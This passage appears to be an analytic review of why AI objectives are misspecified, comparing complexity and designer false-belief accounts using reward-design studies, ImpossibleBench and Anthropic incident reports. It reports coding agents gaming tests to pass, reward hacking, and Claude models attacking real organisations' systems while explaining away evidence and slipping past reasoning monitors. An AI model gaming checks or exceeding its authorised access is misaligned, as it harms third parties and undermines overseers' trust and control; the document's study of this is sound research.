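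A narrower version of the account covers only false beliefs about which actions the agent has and what those actions do. Evidence could refute this version, but it leaves out cases where people forget a wish, run out of time or miscalculate which behaviour will earn the most reward.

### Reading an objective through its author's beliefs

Inverse reward design gets around the two-switch theorem if the agent evaluates the designer's choice using the human's model and then plans using its own. Omar's robot can do this only if it knows what he believes. Suppose the robot thinks he is equally likely to want the flap locked or unlocked, and that there is a 20% chance he has the effect of night mode backwards. It also assumes that people write the reward that fits their wishes and beliefs 95% of the time. When Omar rewards night mode, the robot concludes that he is only 23% likely to want the flap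 locked, so it switches night mode on and the cat gets out.

Suppose the robot also remembers Omar once switching night mode off when he clearly wanted the cat to go out. This raises the probability that he is confused from 20% to 83%, and the probability that he now wants the flap locked from 23% to 79%, so the robot leaves night mode off.

### Complexity that is partly ignorance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* opens by claiming that human preferences are too complex to codify. The attainability factor in its information bound depends on what the designer knows about the environment, even though the bound looks like a measure of the complexity of preferences.

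In the lottery example, the designer needed 2.33 bits for each of a million labels because they had to write the objective before the draw. If they knew the winning label, 2.33 bits would be enough. If they knew only that it was one of a particular thousand, they would need 2,330 bits. Each bit of knowledge about the draw halves the number of bits they must supply about their preferences. Identifying the winning label takes about 20 bits, so 20 bits about the draw can replace more than two million bits about the designer's preferences.

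The designer may know the odds of the draw without knowing its outcome, so this ignorance isn't a false belief. The agent still knows something the designer doesn't, and better knowledge of the agent's situation closes that gap. Only the 2.33 bits for the winning label would remain however much the designer knew about the environment.

### What each account recommends

A survey by Wang and colleagues gives a recent version of the complexity account, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Developers compress many human aims into a single score, so very different behaviours can receive the same score, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabricated one. Training then pushes the model towards these blind spots, where high scores are easier to get. As the model and its evaluator adapt to each other, the blind spots often become stable. The survey sorts remedies into those that compress less, those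 that restrain optimisation, and those that manage how the model and evaluator adapt to each other. It has no separate category for correcting what people believe about the model.

If the belief-gap account is right, the better remedies are to explain the agent to the person or to have the agent ask questions that allow for the person's mistakes. The table shows the main remedies applied to the two houses.

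| Remedy | Ruth (long list) | Omar (false belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller objective | Raises the true reward from 22 to 30 | Helps only if he mentions the flap |
| Correcting beliefs | Changes nothing | Solves the problem |
| Asking questions | Takes up to ten questions | Takes one, if it is about the flap |
| Limiting optimisation | Normal effort gives 30 | Reduces the harm but never helps |

If a robot asked Omar whether he wanted night mode on, he would confidently say yes. The robot has to ask whether he wants the flap unlocked, because he understands that outcome correctly. Ruth's robot would have difficulty knowing what to ask about, since it needs some reason to suspect that she cares about her papers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests that an agent might also learn what people want directly from its environment. Ruth's robot might notice that someone had carefully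 sorted the papers.

Limiting optimisation works only if increasing the stated reward initially leads roughly towards the intended goal. Ruth's robot does well at first and causes trouble only when it tries to gain the last 2 points. But if Omar's robot would switch night mode on half the time without any objective, then optimising his reward harder makes it do so more often, and the cat's chance of staying indoors falls from the start.

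The paper interprets two common ways of limiting optimisation, early stopping and keeping the agent close to its starting policy, as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. Both narrow the gap in knowledge between the person and the agent by restricting what the agent learns, so the agent may miss good options as well as bad ones. Explanations instead narrow the gap by informing the person.

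A fuller objective is harder to specify than it may seem. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot meant to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin. Its reward came from a sensor that counted squares with no visible dirt, so hiding dirt under a rug raised the reward as much as picking it up. The trained robot hid two pieces and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for every piece that the robot hid, or picked up and never delivered. The robot trained with this penalty hid none but delivered only two of the four.

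Osei proves that in this environment the gain in the sensor's score always equals the true reward plus the number of penalised events, so the penalty measures the proxy's error exactly. A designer who can write the penalty can therefore also calculate the true reward, by subtracting those events from the sensor's gain. The remedy worked because Osei already knew every way of cheating. The penalised robot also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

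This reward was wrong because the sensor couldn't measure deliveries. "Deliver the dirt" is simple to state, and the designer had no false beliefs, so neither complexity nor false belief explains the error.

### People writing reward functions

Researchers usually design reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams who described their design process kept adjusting their reward function until the trained car behaved acceptably.

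In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people do this. Most were graduate students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

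The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate. Of the final reward functions, 83% led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

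One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave these states rewards of 1 and −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3. An agent that maximises this reward stays beside the water forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty again, and once thirsty it receives −1 on every step.

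Booth and colleagues traced most of the errors to this way of thinking. 83% of the participants rated how good each state was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

The researchers gave the participants a single, simple aim, so complex goals can't explain the participants' mistakes. False beliefs in the narrow sense don't explain them well either, because the participants knew the rules of the grid. The mistakes do fit the other part of the complexity account, that reward functions are an awkward way to state what people want, and the broad version of the belief-gap account, that people mispredict what agents will do. In this study these are the same explanation, since the participants found reward functions awkward largely because they mispredicted which behaviour would earn the most.

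The study can't show how often people leave out things they want, since nobody had to work out their own wishes. It also covers only one task. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a later experiment with the same task, in which 11 practitioners had to choose reward functions that would satisfy somebody else. Someone choosing for another person can misunderstand that person as well as the agent.

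Booth and colleagues consider their results evidence for inverse reward design, because many of the reward functions worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. But inverse reward design assumes that people choose a reward for the behaviour it produces, and most of these participants rated states one at a time. A robot that didn't account for this might wrongly infer that someone wanted it to stay beside the water permanently.

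Language models now write many reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods. In most of them, a language model writes a reward function, a simulated robot is trained on it, and the model revises the function based on the results. Two of the researchers rated videos of the robots. On tasks such as walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained humanoids scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

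The paper's explanation is that task descriptions usually specify what to achieve but omit much of how to achieve it, which fits the complexity account. People's views on how to do a task may also be harder to pin down. The raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally.

False beliefs could have contributed too. The researchers wrote two simple programs that scored about as well as the trained humanoids by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward was flawed. Its designers may have forgotten to rule out such movements, or may never have imagined that a robot would move that way. We can't determine which from the scores and videos.

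### Coding agents that satisfy the tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested objectives stated in ordinary language. It altered the automatic tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test requires 3. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

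The table gives the results for GPT-5 on tasks whose tests also contradicted one another. The loose instructions were to follow the specification and not to change the tests. The strict ones added that if a test was flawed, GPT-5 should stop and explain why instead of trying to pass.

| Tasks | Instructions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Loose | 92% |
| Short problems | Strict | 1% |
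| Large codebases | Loose | 66% |
| Large codebases | Strict | 54% |
| Large codebases | Strict, with a way to end the task and call a person | 9% |

On the short problems, most of the cheating came from something the instructions left out, and a few sentences were enough to supply it, so the missing wishes were hardly too complex to state. A false belief would explain the omission better if people who write loose instructions don't expect an agent to write code that recognises the test and returns the output needed to pass. The study had no users, so it provides no evidence about what people expect.

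On the large codebases, GPT-5 still cheated in more than half of the tasks after reading instructions that clearly forbade it. Fuller instructions or a better-informed user might not have helped. The models may have learned in training to value passing tests, in which case the misspecified objective was the training reward, not the prompt. Zhong and colleagues didn't examine the training, so this is only a guess.

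The set-up was part of the problem. The researchers instructed the agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the system normally kept reporting the failure and letting them try again. When the researchers gave the agents a phrase that would end the task, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks.

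These models are no longer current, and the tasks were impossible by design. We therefore can't infer from the results how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

### Prompts as incomplete statements of intent

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, apply the theory of proxy rewards to prompts, treating the prompt as the proxy reward and the user's intention as the true reward. They call the prompt a "lossy projection" of that intention, which also includes requirements the user never stated, constraints they took for granted, and alternatives they had already rejected. For example, if a user asks for as much test coverage as possible, an agent can write tests that run every line of code but check nothing.

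This is the most general form of the complexity account, and it has the same drawback as rewriting Omar's mistake as a proxy error. A user may not mention the company's live database because they have too much else to say, or because they think the agent can't reach it. In both cases, the user intends a constraint that the prompt leaves out. Treating the prompt as a proxy doesn't distinguish between these users, although only the second would benefit from learning what the agent can reach.

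The paper's data can't be used to determine how common such gaps are. The transcripts of cheating come from agents that were prompted to look for exploits, so they aren't examples of agents misreading an incomplete request.

Belenky and colleagues' main result suggests that behaviour alone is weak evidence of what went wrong. They trained a small network to recognise cheating in transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 when it had access to the agents' reasoning. A version that was given only the task, the agents' commands and the results scored 0.76.

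### When the prompt was wrong about the agent

An agent's reasoning can mislead investigators too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The company later found a fourth incident. In every case, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

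At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in a longer assessment published in September 2026. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which models interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

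The exercises began with people's false belief about what the agents could do, as the belief-gap account would predict. The same belief may explain why nobody set limits, since a sealed environment contains nothing to protect. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's models, however, the agent knows its own situation and has to allow for the person's mistake, whereas the agents in the exercises received the same mistake in the prompt.

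The lack of a clear statement of the limits also contributed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A short, clear statement of the limits might therefore have prevented that incident.

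Neither complexity nor false belief explains the incident that worried Anthropic most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to interpret the same evidence as coming from a real system when they saw it piece by piece, without the rest of the transcript.

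Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly this time, that their environment was a simulation, so the test can't show how they would act on a real network. Anthropic was also investigating its own models, although it has agreed to give the independent evaluator METR wide access for a separate investigation.

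Nobody knows whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic says its July claims about what the models believed were too strong because they were based only on what the models said. Its examination of Mythos 5's internal activity found only weak evidence that the model's beliefs differed from what it wrote. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they missed this incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. In Xu and colleagues' theory, agents keep their false beliefs because they can't represent the truth or never see evidence against them, whereas Mythos 5 saw the evidence and explained it away.
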